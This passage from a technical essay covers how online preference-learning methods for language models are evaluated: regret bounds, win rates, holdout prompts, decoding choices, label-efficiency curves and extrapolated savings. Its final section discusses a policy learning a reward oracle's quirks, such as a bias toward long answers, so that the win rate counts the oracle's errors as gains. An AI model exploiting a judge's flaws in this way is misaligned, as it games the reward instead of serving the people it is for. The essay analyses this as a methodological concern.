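Language-model experiments are probably far from that point. A prompt has too many possible answers for even 50,000 labels to cover. Learners generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the effective number of options is smaller, but nobody knows how much smaller. The theorem shows that the two kinds of regret can conflict, but not that a low-regret strategy will produce the worse policy at a realistic label budget. Experiments that measure both, like the one in the previous section, are therefore still necessary.

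Later work makes the conflict look milder in one situation and sharper in another. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) considers a learner that gathers data in one task and then recommends a fixed policy for a second. If the two tasks are the same, a learner can achieve the best possible worst-case rates for both kinds of regret, with cumulative regret growing as √T and simple regret falling as 1/√T. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns how fast simple regret falls on a particular problem, not on the hardest problem for each T.

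If the goal changes between the tasks, a learner with √T cumulative regret may have simple regret that falls only as T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.01 at a rate of T^(−1/2). The learner stopped trying options that were poor under the old goal, so it has little data on them when the new goal makes one of them the best. Xu and colleagues give the example of a health app that first rewards healthy behaviour and later also takes into account how often users respond. A company that collects labels from one group of users and then deploys the policy to another with different tastes could have the same problem. Xu and colleagues propose acting at random in some fraction of rounds, and in a larger fraction when the second task matters more.

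### Regret bounds and learning curves

Papers on online preference learning often prove a regret bound, a formula that cumulative regret will almost certainly not exceed. Many of these bounds grow with √T, where T is the number of rounds. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) credits Saha with two algorithms that have such bounds when each option's score is a linear function of its features. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) proves that average regret per round falls as √(log T / T), so a learner needs roughly four times as many labels to halve its average regret.

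The constants in front of √T can be very large, again because the sigmoid flattens. When the outcome of a comparison is almost certain, it reveals little about the rewards, and many proofs account for this with a factor of 1/κ. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) calculates that, for rewards between −B and B, this factor is 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), which is about 10 for B = 1 and about 22,000 for B = 5. With B = 5 and 50,000 rounds, a bound of 22,000 × √T is about 4.9 million. No answer can fall short by more than 10 points, so regret cannot exceed 500,000, and the bound, though true, is of no practical use with that many labels. The paper offers an algorithm that reduces the dependence on 1/κ for the sigmoid.

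Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, avoid the exponential factor, but their algorithm improves more slowly. Its regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For β = 0.02, a value close to those used in practice, the exponent is 0.505, barely worse than the 0.5 of a square root. For β = 1 it is 0.67. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers.

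They also show how an earlier method, VPO, can get stuck. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have 0. VPO favours answers whose rewards are uncertain relative to a fixed comparison policy. If it has not yet tried the good answer, both bad ones count as uncertain, so it keeps comparing them with each other and learns nothing about the good one. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least half a point per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β. For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan prove a similar, weaker result for a sampling scheme like that of XPO, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

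An experimental win-rate curve cannot confirm or refute most of these results. Li and Yan's regret includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and win rate does not, so a policy that moves far can have both a higher win rate and more regret. The bounds usually sum regret over the whole run, while most published curves show the current policy's win rate. The number of updates also differs. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for running only a few rounds of batch learning when the theory behind them assumes many. Their own passive baseline, with 50,000 labels in batches of 128, makes about 390 updates, which is much closer to the theory but still far from one update per label.

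Even a complete online win-rate curve isn't enough to determine how fast regret grows. Suppose a learner's online win rate levels off at 80%. If W* is 80%, the learner has found the best answers and adds no further regret. If W* is 95%, it loses another 15 wins per 100 answers for as long as it runs, so its regret grows linearly and will eventually exceed any √T bound. The curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of W*.

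## Holdout prompts, reference answers and greedy decoding

The regret formulas in the previous section take the offline win rate as given. That rate depends on the held-out prompts, the reference answers the policy has to beat and the method of decoding text from the policy's probabilities.

1. Set aside a fixed list of prompts, often about 1,000, that training will never use.
2. Collect one reference answer to each prompt, have the oracle score them and save the scores.
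3. Freeze a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy at one moment of training.
4. Have the checkpoint answer every holdout prompt, usually by greedy decoding.
5. Have the oracle score these answers.
6. Compare each score with the reference answer's score and average over the prompts.
7. Continue training and repeat steps 3 to 6 at set intervals.

Singhal and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 25 iterations, so a run of 500 iterations gave 20 checkpoints. With 1,000 prompts, evaluating all 20 requires 21,000 scores, including 1,000 for the reference answers. These scores don't count towards the label budget.

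### The prompts

A fixed set of holdout prompts makes checkpoints comparable. If the experimenter drew new prompts each time, a batch that happened to suit the policy would raise the win rate, which would look like progress.

Holdout prompts are kept out of training so that memorised answers don't inflate the win rate. On a training prompt, the policy has already learned which of its answers won, and it may repeat that answer without having improved at anything else. To check for memorisation, an experimenter can also compute the win rate on some training prompts. If it is much higher there than on the holdout prompts, the policy has probably memorised answers. This test fails if the holdout set contains near-copies of training prompts.

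Holdout prompts usually come from the same collection as the training prompts, so a high win rate on them is weak evidence about other kinds of request. The win rate also reflects only one wording of each request. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites research in which minor changes to a prompt substantially altered a language model's behaviour.

Using a fixed set of prompts also produces a similar sampling error at most checkpoints. If the 1,000 prompts happen to favour the policy by two percentage points, they will favour most checkpoints by about that much, so the curve will look smooth but be about two points too high.

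### Choosing a checkpoint

Training can make a policy worse, so experimenters often keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate. Reporting that same win rate overstates the policy's performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 65%, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 1.5 points. The highest measured win rate will be 67.8% on average, which is 2.8 points too high. In practice the bias is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers and their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias is 1.4 points, which can still change the ranking of two methods with similar win rates.

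The remedy is to choose on one holdout set and report on another, as Asghari and colleagues did with 1,000 prompts for each purpose.

Tuning creates the same bias, because a method tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for IPO, an alternative to DPO, and reported the best results. This favours IPO slightly if they used the same prompts for tuning and reporting. They also chose one setting of their own SEA learner by a coarse search, but ran its rivals APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers.

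### How precise the number is

For a hard count, a win rate of p on n prompts has a standard error of

√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

For a win rate of 65% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points. The true win rate is probably within two standard errors of the measured one, between 62% and 68%. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The averaged win rate has a smaller error, because preference probabilities are usually less spread out than ones and zeros. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.8 points.

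Comparing two policies on the same prompts is more precise than these figures suggest. Suppose policy E beats the reference on 650 of 1,000 prompts and policy F on 620.

| | F beats the reference | F loses |
|---|---|---|
| E beats the reference | 560 | 90 |
| E loses | 60 | 290 |

E and F answered the same prompts and had the same result on 850 of them, so their three-point difference comes entirely from the other 150. E won 90 of those and F won the other 60. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so E leads by about two and a half standard errors. If they had answered different prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and E's lead could easily be luck.

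Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculated how many such disagreements an experimenter needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better. If the better model wins 60% of them, the experimenter needs 153, so the 150 in this example are just short of enough. If it wins only 55%, the experimenter needs 617.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method produce different policies because the random seed affects which answers the policy samples during training, and therefore what it learns. If the true win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the mean of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points from this source alone.

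Singhal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and after 400 iterations the win rates ranged from 63.3% to 65.3%. They also tried sending three fixed shares of the prompts to the oracle, with one run for each share. These win rates mostly differed by only a point or two, in no consistent order, and they note that confirming the pattern would take more seeds.

Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds. Papers often report a mean and one standard error, and readers double the standard error to get a 95% range. With three runs, the right multiplier is 4.3, so "65% ± 1" means roughly 61% to 69%.

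Few studies use more seeds, because training takes so much computation. Liu and colleagues' experiments took about two years of computing time on A100 graphics processors. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports results over 50 seeds and 1,000 holdout prompts, but in that experiment each run trained only a reward model's scoring head, not the language model that wrote the answers.

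### The reference answers

Liu and colleagues used both common references. To compare methods at one model size, they used the starting model's answers as the reference. To compare across sizes, they used the summaries in the dataset, because each size had its own starting model.

When the starting model supplies the reference answers, a win rate of 50% means no progress, which makes the curve easy to read. At the first checkpoint, greedy decoding produces exactly the reference answers, so every comparison is a tie. The win rate is then 50% if ties count as half a win. Counting only outright wins would give 0%, and would keep understating the win rate for as long as many answers stayed the same.

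A win rate against the starting model measures improvement, so a policy that wins 80% against a poor starting model may be worse than one that wins 60% against a good one. Singhal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model won about 64% of its comparisons with its starting model. On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, it won 11% against GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model from OpenAI.

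Dataset answers give different models a common baseline, but the answers vary in quality. The oracle may also score a model's tidy prose above a Reddit user's own summary for reasons that have little to do with summarising.

Either reference can become too easy to beat. If two policies each lose to it on about 30 of 1,000 prompts, their results can differ on at most about 60. That is too few to detect even a 65-to-35 split, which takes 67 such prompts by Don-Yehiya and colleagues' calculation.

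A reference that is too strong causes the same problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, with language models as judges and each of the 22 in turn as the reference. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model and the worst reference. On about 500 prompts it beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. The ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairs, compared with 0.96 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-table model. Very weak models also made poor references. With o3 as the reference, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average, so collecting 617 disagreements would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

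Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mediocre reference for long leaderboards and direct comparison for sets of up to three models. With a reward oracle, direct comparison requires no extra scoring, because the oracle has already scored both policies' answers to the same prompts. An experimenter who saves the scores as well as the wins and losses can switch to a stronger reference later without running the policies again.

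### Win rates that run in a circle

A reward oracle's scores for one prompt cannot rank policies in a cycle, but win rates over several prompts can, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The scores below, for three invented policies, give an example.

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| J | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

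G beats H on prompts 1 and 3, H beats J on prompts 1 and 2, and J beats G on prompts 2 and 3. Each policy therefore has a win rate of 67% against the next one. The averaged version has the same cycle, with each win rate at 53%.

The winner then depends on the choice of reference. If G is the reference, J has a win rate of 67% and H has 33%. If H is the reference, G has 67% and J has 33%. All three have the same mean score, which is another reason to print the means next to the win rates.

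*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that a win rate against a chosen reference does not require the Bradley-Terry model, so it still correctly measures how often a policy beats that reference when preferences are circular. However, it is a mistake to treat it as a ranking of the policies against each other.

Language models that compare two answers, instead of scoring each one separately, can rank A above B, B above C and C above A even on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of three models at a time. Its judgments were circular on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23%.

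One cause of circular preferences is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer based on whether it comes first or second. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circular preferences on prompts where the order made no difference. Some later judges were less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo, though on a different task, judging long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

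These circles mostly averaged out over a whole set of prompts. Xu and colleagues found no circle in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. The ranking still depended on the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 served as the reference in turn. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's inconsistency, but G, H and J show that a perfectly consistent scorer can have the same effect, so the judge may be only partly responsible.

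Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit one Bradley-Terry strength to each. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. For a handful of training methods and a reward oracle, it is simpler to print the full table of direct win rates, where readers can see any circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

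### Why training samples and evaluation does not

Liu et al. and Singhal et al. both sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 during training and used greedy decoding for the offline win rate. At a temperature of 1, sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly. At 0.7, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% becomes 64% to 36%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

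Training samples answers at random because two greedy answers to the same prompt would be identical, and a label comparing them would carry no information. Evaluation uses greedy decoding, which gives the same answers every time, so one checkpoint cannot beat another through lucky draws. This makes the result repeatable, but it does not reduce the error from having only 1,000 prompts.

With greedy decoding, the win rate also depends on only one of a policy's possible answers to each prompt. If 60% of the policy's answers to every prompt score 0.2 above the reference and 40% score 3 below it, but greedy decoding always produces one of the better answers, the win rate is 100%.

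| Measure | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Hard win rate | 100% | 60% |
| Averaged win rate | 55% | 35% |
| Mean lead over the reference | +0.20 | −1.08 |

If a product samples its answers, two times in five its users will get an answer much worse than the reference, and the greedy evaluation will miss all of these answers. The evaluation could also understate the model's quality, since the hard win rate would be 0% if the greedy answer were always one of the worse ones.

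Greedy decoding can also make small changes in the policy look large. If a prompt has two possible answers and training raises the better one's probability from 49% to 51%, the greedy result may change from a loss to a win, while the sampled win rate rises by two points.

The evaluation should use the same decoding as the product. If the product samples, drawing several answers per prompt gives a better estimate of the win rate and shows how often the policy gives a very poor answer. Singhal and colleagues used greedy decoding for the oracle's win rate but sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for AlpacaEval. Their two tests therefore use different judges and also measure different behaviour by the same model.

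### When only the top-ranked answer counts

The choice between one answer and the whole distribution also affects what theorists can prove about regret. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, studied a simple online method in which, each round, the policy samples answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. The learner then refits its reward model to all the choices so far and updates the policy. Kang calls this method greedy because it never chooses an answer just to learn something. The word has a different meaning in "greedy decoding".

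After each update, the policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(η × R(y)),

where π₀ is the starting policy, R is the learned reward and η sets how strongly the policy follows it. This is the best policy for someone who wants a high learned reward but subtracts a penalty, with weight 1/η, for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Kang cites an earlier proof that, when regret includes this penalty, the method's cumulative regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

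Kang's own criterion, temperature-zero regret, counts only the top-ranked answer. This is the answer with the highest learned reward among all those the starting policy could give. The regret of a round is the expected value of

r(y*) − r(ŷ),

where r is the true reward, y* the best answer and ŷ the top-ranked one. Kang proves that the sum over all rounds stays below a constant, however long the method runs. The same holds for an idealised version of online DPO.

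Total regret stays finite because the estimated rewards can rank the best answer first while still being slightly wrong. Suppose the best answer's true reward is always at least 0.2 higher than any other answer's. Once every estimated reward is less than 0.1 from its true value, the top-ranked answer is the best one and adds no regret. The chance that a wrong answer still ranks first falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected regret has a finite sum.

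Small errors in the estimates continue to affect the KL-regularised criterion because they change the probabilities of all the answers. Kang attributes the remaining logarithmic regret to the policy's randomness. But the ideal policy under that criterion is also random, so it seems more accurate to attribute the regret to small errors in how the learned policy distributes probability.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

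- Raters' choices follow Bradley-Terry, or its extension to more than two answers.
- The true reward is one of the functions that the learner can fit, and these form a bounded, well-behaved (compact) set.
- Every prompt has a single best answer, which leads all the others by at least some fixed amount.
- The learner finds the exact best fit to its data in every round.

The third is hard to accept for text, since changing a comma in the best answer usually produces another answer that is almost as good. Kang defends it by arguing that experimenters can often treat answers as the same when people could not tell them apart.

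The constant can also be very large. For pairs of answers, Kang's bound contains the factor e^(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute value of the reward. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 for η = 1 and more than 10^34 for η = 10, which corresponds to the penalty weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used with DPO. At η = 10, the bound therefore guarantees nothing for a realistic number of labels.

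Kang also ran a small simulation with six possible answers and no language model. Total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, at between 5.5 and 7.5 depending on η. Kang found this problem by searching random ones for a clear gap between the best and second-best answers, but regret also levelled off in a problem with a much smaller gap. In both problems, one of the two answers in every duel came from the starting policy, which chose uniformly among the six, so the learner kept seeing all of them.

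Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely complete answer, so an offline win rate with greedy decoding does not measure temperature-zero regret. Suppose a policy begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and that "Yes" has three equally likely continuations while "No" has only one. Greedy decoding begins with "Yes" and produces an answer with probability 20%, although the "No" answer has probability 40%.

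Even the most probable complete answer may not have the highest learned reward, because its probability also depends on the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives one answer 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and their learned rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. With η = 1, the first answer is still almost twice as probable as the second after the update.

An experimenter can approximate the top-ranked answer by having the policy write many candidates and keeping the one that the learned reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues tested some of their agents this way. As with selected training answers, the win rate may overstate the performance of a product that runs the policy without this selection.

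## Comparing methods at every label budget

Measuring the offline win rate only at the end of training evaluates a method at a single label budget. A team with only a quarter of those labels needs to know the win rate a quarter of the way through. Experimenters therefore plot each checkpoint's offline win rate against the number of labels used by that point.

The vertical gap between two curves shows how much better one policy is for the same number of labels. The horizontal gap shows how many fewer labels one method needs to reach the same win rate. Where both curves are nearly flat, a small vertical gap corresponds to a large horizontal one, so a difference of a point or two in win rate can be presented as a large gain in label efficiency.

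### Three summaries of a curve

The final win rate is the height of the curve at its last checkpoint. The labels needed to reach a chosen win rate show what a given quality costs. The area under the curve, divided by the budget, is the curve's average height. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023), a benchmark for methods that choose which examples to label, defines it for a classifier as

area = (1/B) × Σ accuracy at step i, for i from 1 to B,

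where B is the budget. With win rate in place of accuracy, this is the expected win rate of the policy handed over if the money is equally likely to run out at any point. It differs from the online win rate, which averages over the training answers.

Suppose methods K and L have these offline win rates.

| Labels used | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 56% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 64% |
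| 30,000 | 68% | 70% |
| 40,000 | 68% | 72% |

With straight lines between the checkpoints, the summaries are as follows.

| Summary | K | L | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final win rate | 68% | 72% | L |
| Labels to reach 60% | 7,100 | 15,000 | K |
| Labels to reach 68% | 30,000 | 26,700 | L |
| Area over 40,000 labels | 64.5% | 62.8% | K |

A paper could truthfully report either that K needs half as many labels as L or that K never reaches a 70% win rate. An author who picks the target after seeing the curves can therefore choose which method looks better. Plotting the labels needed for a range of targets is safer. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024), which used double Thompson sampling, did this, and Liu and colleagues later did the same.

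The area has the same weakness, because it depends on where the budget ends. If both curves stay flat after 40,000 labels, L's area overtakes K's at 57,500. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) deals with this by ending the budget when some method reaches 99% of the accuracy that labelling the full dataset would give, or when the best method has gained less than 2% over the last fifth of the run. Online preference training has no fully labelled dataset, so the first condition can't be used, but the second would still apply.

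Noise also affects the label counts. If a method's win rate is 69%, 70.5%, 69.5% and 71% at successive checkpoints, it rises past 70% twice, and counting only the first time favours methods with erratic curves. Smoothing every curve the same way before finding the crossing reduces this problem.

*When does Active Learning Work?* (2014) warns that comparing two learning curves directly can be misleading because neighbouring points on a curve are correlated. A lead at twenty checkpoints is therefore not the same as twenty independent wins. A run with a lucky start can stay ahead for a long time without learning any faster. The paper proposes comparing the gains from one step to the next.

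### Labels, steps or compute

Labels are the natural horizontal axis when labelling is the main cost, but a method can save labels by using more of another resource, such as compute. Over three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, Singhal and colleagues' method used 81,800 labels and about 160 GPU-hours, while ordinary online DPO used 192,000 labels and about 67 GPU-hours. On a plot of win rate against GPU-hours, online DPO leads until about 12 GPU-hours per run, when Singhal and colleagues' method overtakes it.

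The prices of labels and GPU time determine which plot matters. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra 93 hours cost $186 and save 110,200 labels, which is less than 0.2 cents per label saved. If human labels cost $1 or more each, the extra computing cost is trivial by comparison.

A plot against training steps shows how much the policy improves per update. Singhal and colleagues included one to check that their method's advantage did not come merely from sending fewer prompts to the oracle.

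The scale of the axis also matters. The first 20,000 labels take up a tenth of a linear axis that runs to 200,000, but more than half of a logarithmic axis that starts at 1,000 and ends at the same point. Equal distances on a log axis represent equal ratios, so a method that always needs a third as many labels as another has the same curve shifted left by a fixed distance. If the horizontal gap between the curves widens to the right, the proportional saving is growing. Asghari and colleagues use a log axis for this reason and argue that linear axes hide such differences.

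A log axis can make a method look better than it is. The step from 100,000 to 200,000 labels looks as wide as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, although it takes a hundred times as many labels. Measuring area on a log axis would also give most of the weight to the early checkpoints, so the result would no longer be an average over labels.

### A tenfold saving in labels

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest label savings so far from this kind of experiment. Their starting policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Their oracle, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, was trained on real human feedback.

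The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, summarisation, maths, science and other subjects. The team used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and checkpoints, and another 1,000 for the reported win rates. During training, the policy sampled each token from the five most probable. In evaluation, both the trained and starting policies used greedy decoding, which the paper calls a top-1 policy.

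The team compared four methods:

- Offline training collects all the labels first, on answers from the starting policy. It then fits a reward model and trains the policy against it.
- Periodic training repeats this procedure every 25,600 labels. Each time, the latest policy writes the new answers, and both models train again from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online training updates the reward model and then the policy after every 64 labels.
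- Information-directed exploration is online training with 200 small additional networks in the reward model. They work in twos, which gives 100 different estimates of each reward, and the method asks the rater about the pair of answers on which these estimates disagree most.

With earlier online methods, the policy improves for a while and then collapses. In the team's basic update, each answer receives a signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer an 80% chance, the signals are +0.3 for that answer and −0.3 for the other. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and −0.25.

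The paper shows that the nudge works but not why. One plausible reason is that a negative signal lowers the probability of one of the policy's own answers without specifying a replacement, and the nudge partly offsets this effect.

The team also tried lowering the learning rate and returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, but both gave a lower win rate than the nudge. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also shows how an endpoint chosen afterwards can mislead. Suppose a method climbs to 72% after 60,000 labels and falls to 45% by 100,000. A paper that reports only the best checkpoint will give 72%, the same figure as for a method that stays there, and omit the fall that the full curve shows. It may also count only 60,000 labels, although the experimenter had to continue past the peak to recognise it.

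Offline training also involved choosing a checkpoint. The team saved one every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on the selection prompts. With 200,000 labels, there are about 20 checkpoints, and choosing among them takes about 20,000 extra oracle comparisons, which don't count as training labels. A company that used human raters throughout would have to pay for these comparisons too.

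Information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. Periodic and online training did better than offline training but worse than exploration. Periodic training had not completed its first round at 20,000 labels, so any advantage over offline training can appear only later.

The reduction in labels comes from the combination of online updates, the nudge, extra training pairs and uncertainty, so exploration alone does not account for all of it. Computing does not fall by the same proportion. The online method generates 32 answers for each label, because it trains on many answers that the rater never sees, whereas offline training generates about four. If the exploration method keeps the online method's updates, 20,000 labels require 640,000 generated answers, about a fifth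 fewer than the 800,000 required for offline training on 200,000 labels.

The team says it did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It developed all four methods by trial and error, and a less well-tuned offline baseline would increase the ratio. The paper does not report how much the win rates vary between random seeds.

### Why small errors become large ratios

Asghari and colleagues fit the curves for exploration and offline training with the formula

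w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the formula gives 50%, and b sets how fast the policy's share of losses shrinks. With b = 0.1, for example, ten times as many labels reduce the losses by about a fifth, so a win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

The win rate cannot exceed 100%, so as it rises, each further percentage point takes more labels than the one before. A small error in a measured win rate therefore has a large effect on the estimated number of labels needed to reach it. Suppose the offline curve follows the formula with b = 0.1, and exploration appears to need a tenth as many labels. The table shows the correct ratio if exploration's true win rate is one percentage point lower or higher than measured.

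| Measured win rate | Ratio if the true rate is 1 point lower | Ratio if it is 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 14 |
| 80% | 6 | 17 |
| 90% | 4 | 29 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 93 |

One percentage point is close to the standard error of an averaged win rate on 1,000 prompts, before counting variation between training runs. At a moderate win rate, a measured tenfold saving would still be large after an error of this size. The curves are invented, but they show why a paper should report a label ratio with a range and the win rate at which it was measured.

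### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The paper's abstract also projects that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. No one ran either experiment, and the projection comes from extending the fitted curves.

The team doesn't give the values of a and b, but the ratio of exploration's b to the offline b can be worked out from the two headline results. In the measured result, 20,000 exploration labels match 200,000 offline labels, and in the projected one, 1 million match 1 billion. Exploration's labels therefore rise 50-fold while the offline labels rise 5,000-fold. Under the formula, 50 raised to the ratio of the two b's must equal 5,000, so the ratio is about 2.18. If it were 10% smaller, the projected gain would be about 430 times instead of 1,000, and if it were 10% larger, about 2,300 times.

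The projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data, so it depends mostly on how the weaker method would behave at budgets far larger than anyone has tried. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also treats the measured saving as well supported and the projected one as much less certain, partly because the whole study depends on one simulated rater.

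The formula also assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, no finite lead in score guarantees a win, so even the best possible answers have a win rate below 100%, and a real policy will probably level off lower still. The projection could therefore be wrong in either direction. If offline training levels off below exploration's win rate, no number of offline labels will match it, and the ratio has no finite value. If exploration levels off first while offline training keeps improving, the ratio will shrink.

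Such ceilings matter in practice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and tried to predict its pass rate from the earlier part of the run. A power law fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours changed the prediction to 74%. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable ceiling predicted 64.5% from either starting point. Asghari and colleagues' formula is a power law with its ceiling fixed at 100%.

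Khatri and colleagues extrapolated their fitted curve to twice the compute it covered, and the continued run followed the prediction, but predictions within one training run are not always that accurate. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of fitted curves varied with the mix of training data and the subject being tested.

Estimating a curve's ceiling requires measurements at enough label budgets. In *To Label or Not to Label*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2025) fit image classifiers' curves of accuracy against number of labels with a four-parameter formula that includes a ceiling, which requires accuracies at four or more budgets. An experimenter with a win-rate curve can easily test any such formula by fitting it to the first half of the labels and checking whether it predicts the rest of the curve.

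### Ten times and two to five times

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that SEA, their Thompson-sampling learner, was two to five times as label-efficient as its baseline. Asghari and colleagues describe gains of that size as typical of earlier work on exploration. They measured their own method's gain against a different baseline, so the two ratios do not show that their method is at least twice as good as SEA.

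SEA's baseline was passive online DPO, which learns from its own latest answers, while DeepMind's tenfold gain is over offline training, which does not. If passive online training needed a third as many labels as offline training, SEA's two- to fivefold gain would be six- to fifteenfold over offline training, provided all the ratios refer to the same win rate. The DeepMind comparison closest to SEA's is between exploration and plain online training, but the paper plots those two curves without stating a ratio.

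The experiments also differ in model size, range of prompts and type of oracle, all of which affect the curves. Showing which method needs fewer labels would require running both with the same starting model, prompts and oracle.

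## What is circular when one reward model trains and judges

Liu and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues each used one reward oracle both to label the training pairs and to compute the win rate. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the win rate is meant to measure.

Comparing how few labels each learner needs to satisfy a given oracle tests learning. No other judge could grade the result better, because the oracle's preferences are the target by definition, just as the word list is the target in a memory test.

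Whether a higher win rate means the model is better for people depends on the oracle as well as the learner. If the oracle scores long answers too highly, its labels train the policy to write long answers, and the win rate then counts the extra length as an improvement, even if people dislike it.

### The case for a single judge and the case against

The defence is that an experimenter wants to carry over the choice of training method to real use, and can discard the policy trained in the simulation. A method that learns complicated preferences from few comparisons should do so again with human raters, provided that human preferences are about as hard to learn as the oracle's. This is why Asghari and colleagues made their oracle so much larger than the policy. The learner also receives only the winner of each pair, so its 20,000 labels carry at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, far too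 little to copy a large reward model's quirks in detail.

But a learner needs few labels to pick up an oracle's simple quirks. If an oracle picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a few hundred labels are enough to reveal the pattern. A learner that needs fewer labels to learn the oracle's preferences may also need fewer to learn its mistakes, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose training raises the oracle's score for learner P's answers by 1.2 points, of which 0.6 is real quality and 0.6 is the oracle's error. Learner Q gains 0.8 points of quality and 0.2 of error. The averaged win rates under the oracle would be 77% for P and 73% for Q, but on quality alone they would be 65% for P and 69% for Q.

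A large oracle may also be easier to learn from than people, because its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and because both it and the learner's reward model are language models. Gao and colleagues warn that results from simulated raters might not transfer to real ones, partly because different reward models' scores are substantially correlated.

The objection doesn't affect the question about learning. For the question about people, the defence requires evidence that simulated and human rankings of methods agree. Dubois and colleagues found such agreement for their simulated annotators, but another oracle could have different errors, so their result may not hold for Skywork or a Gemini-based reward model.

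### How directly the policy meets its judge

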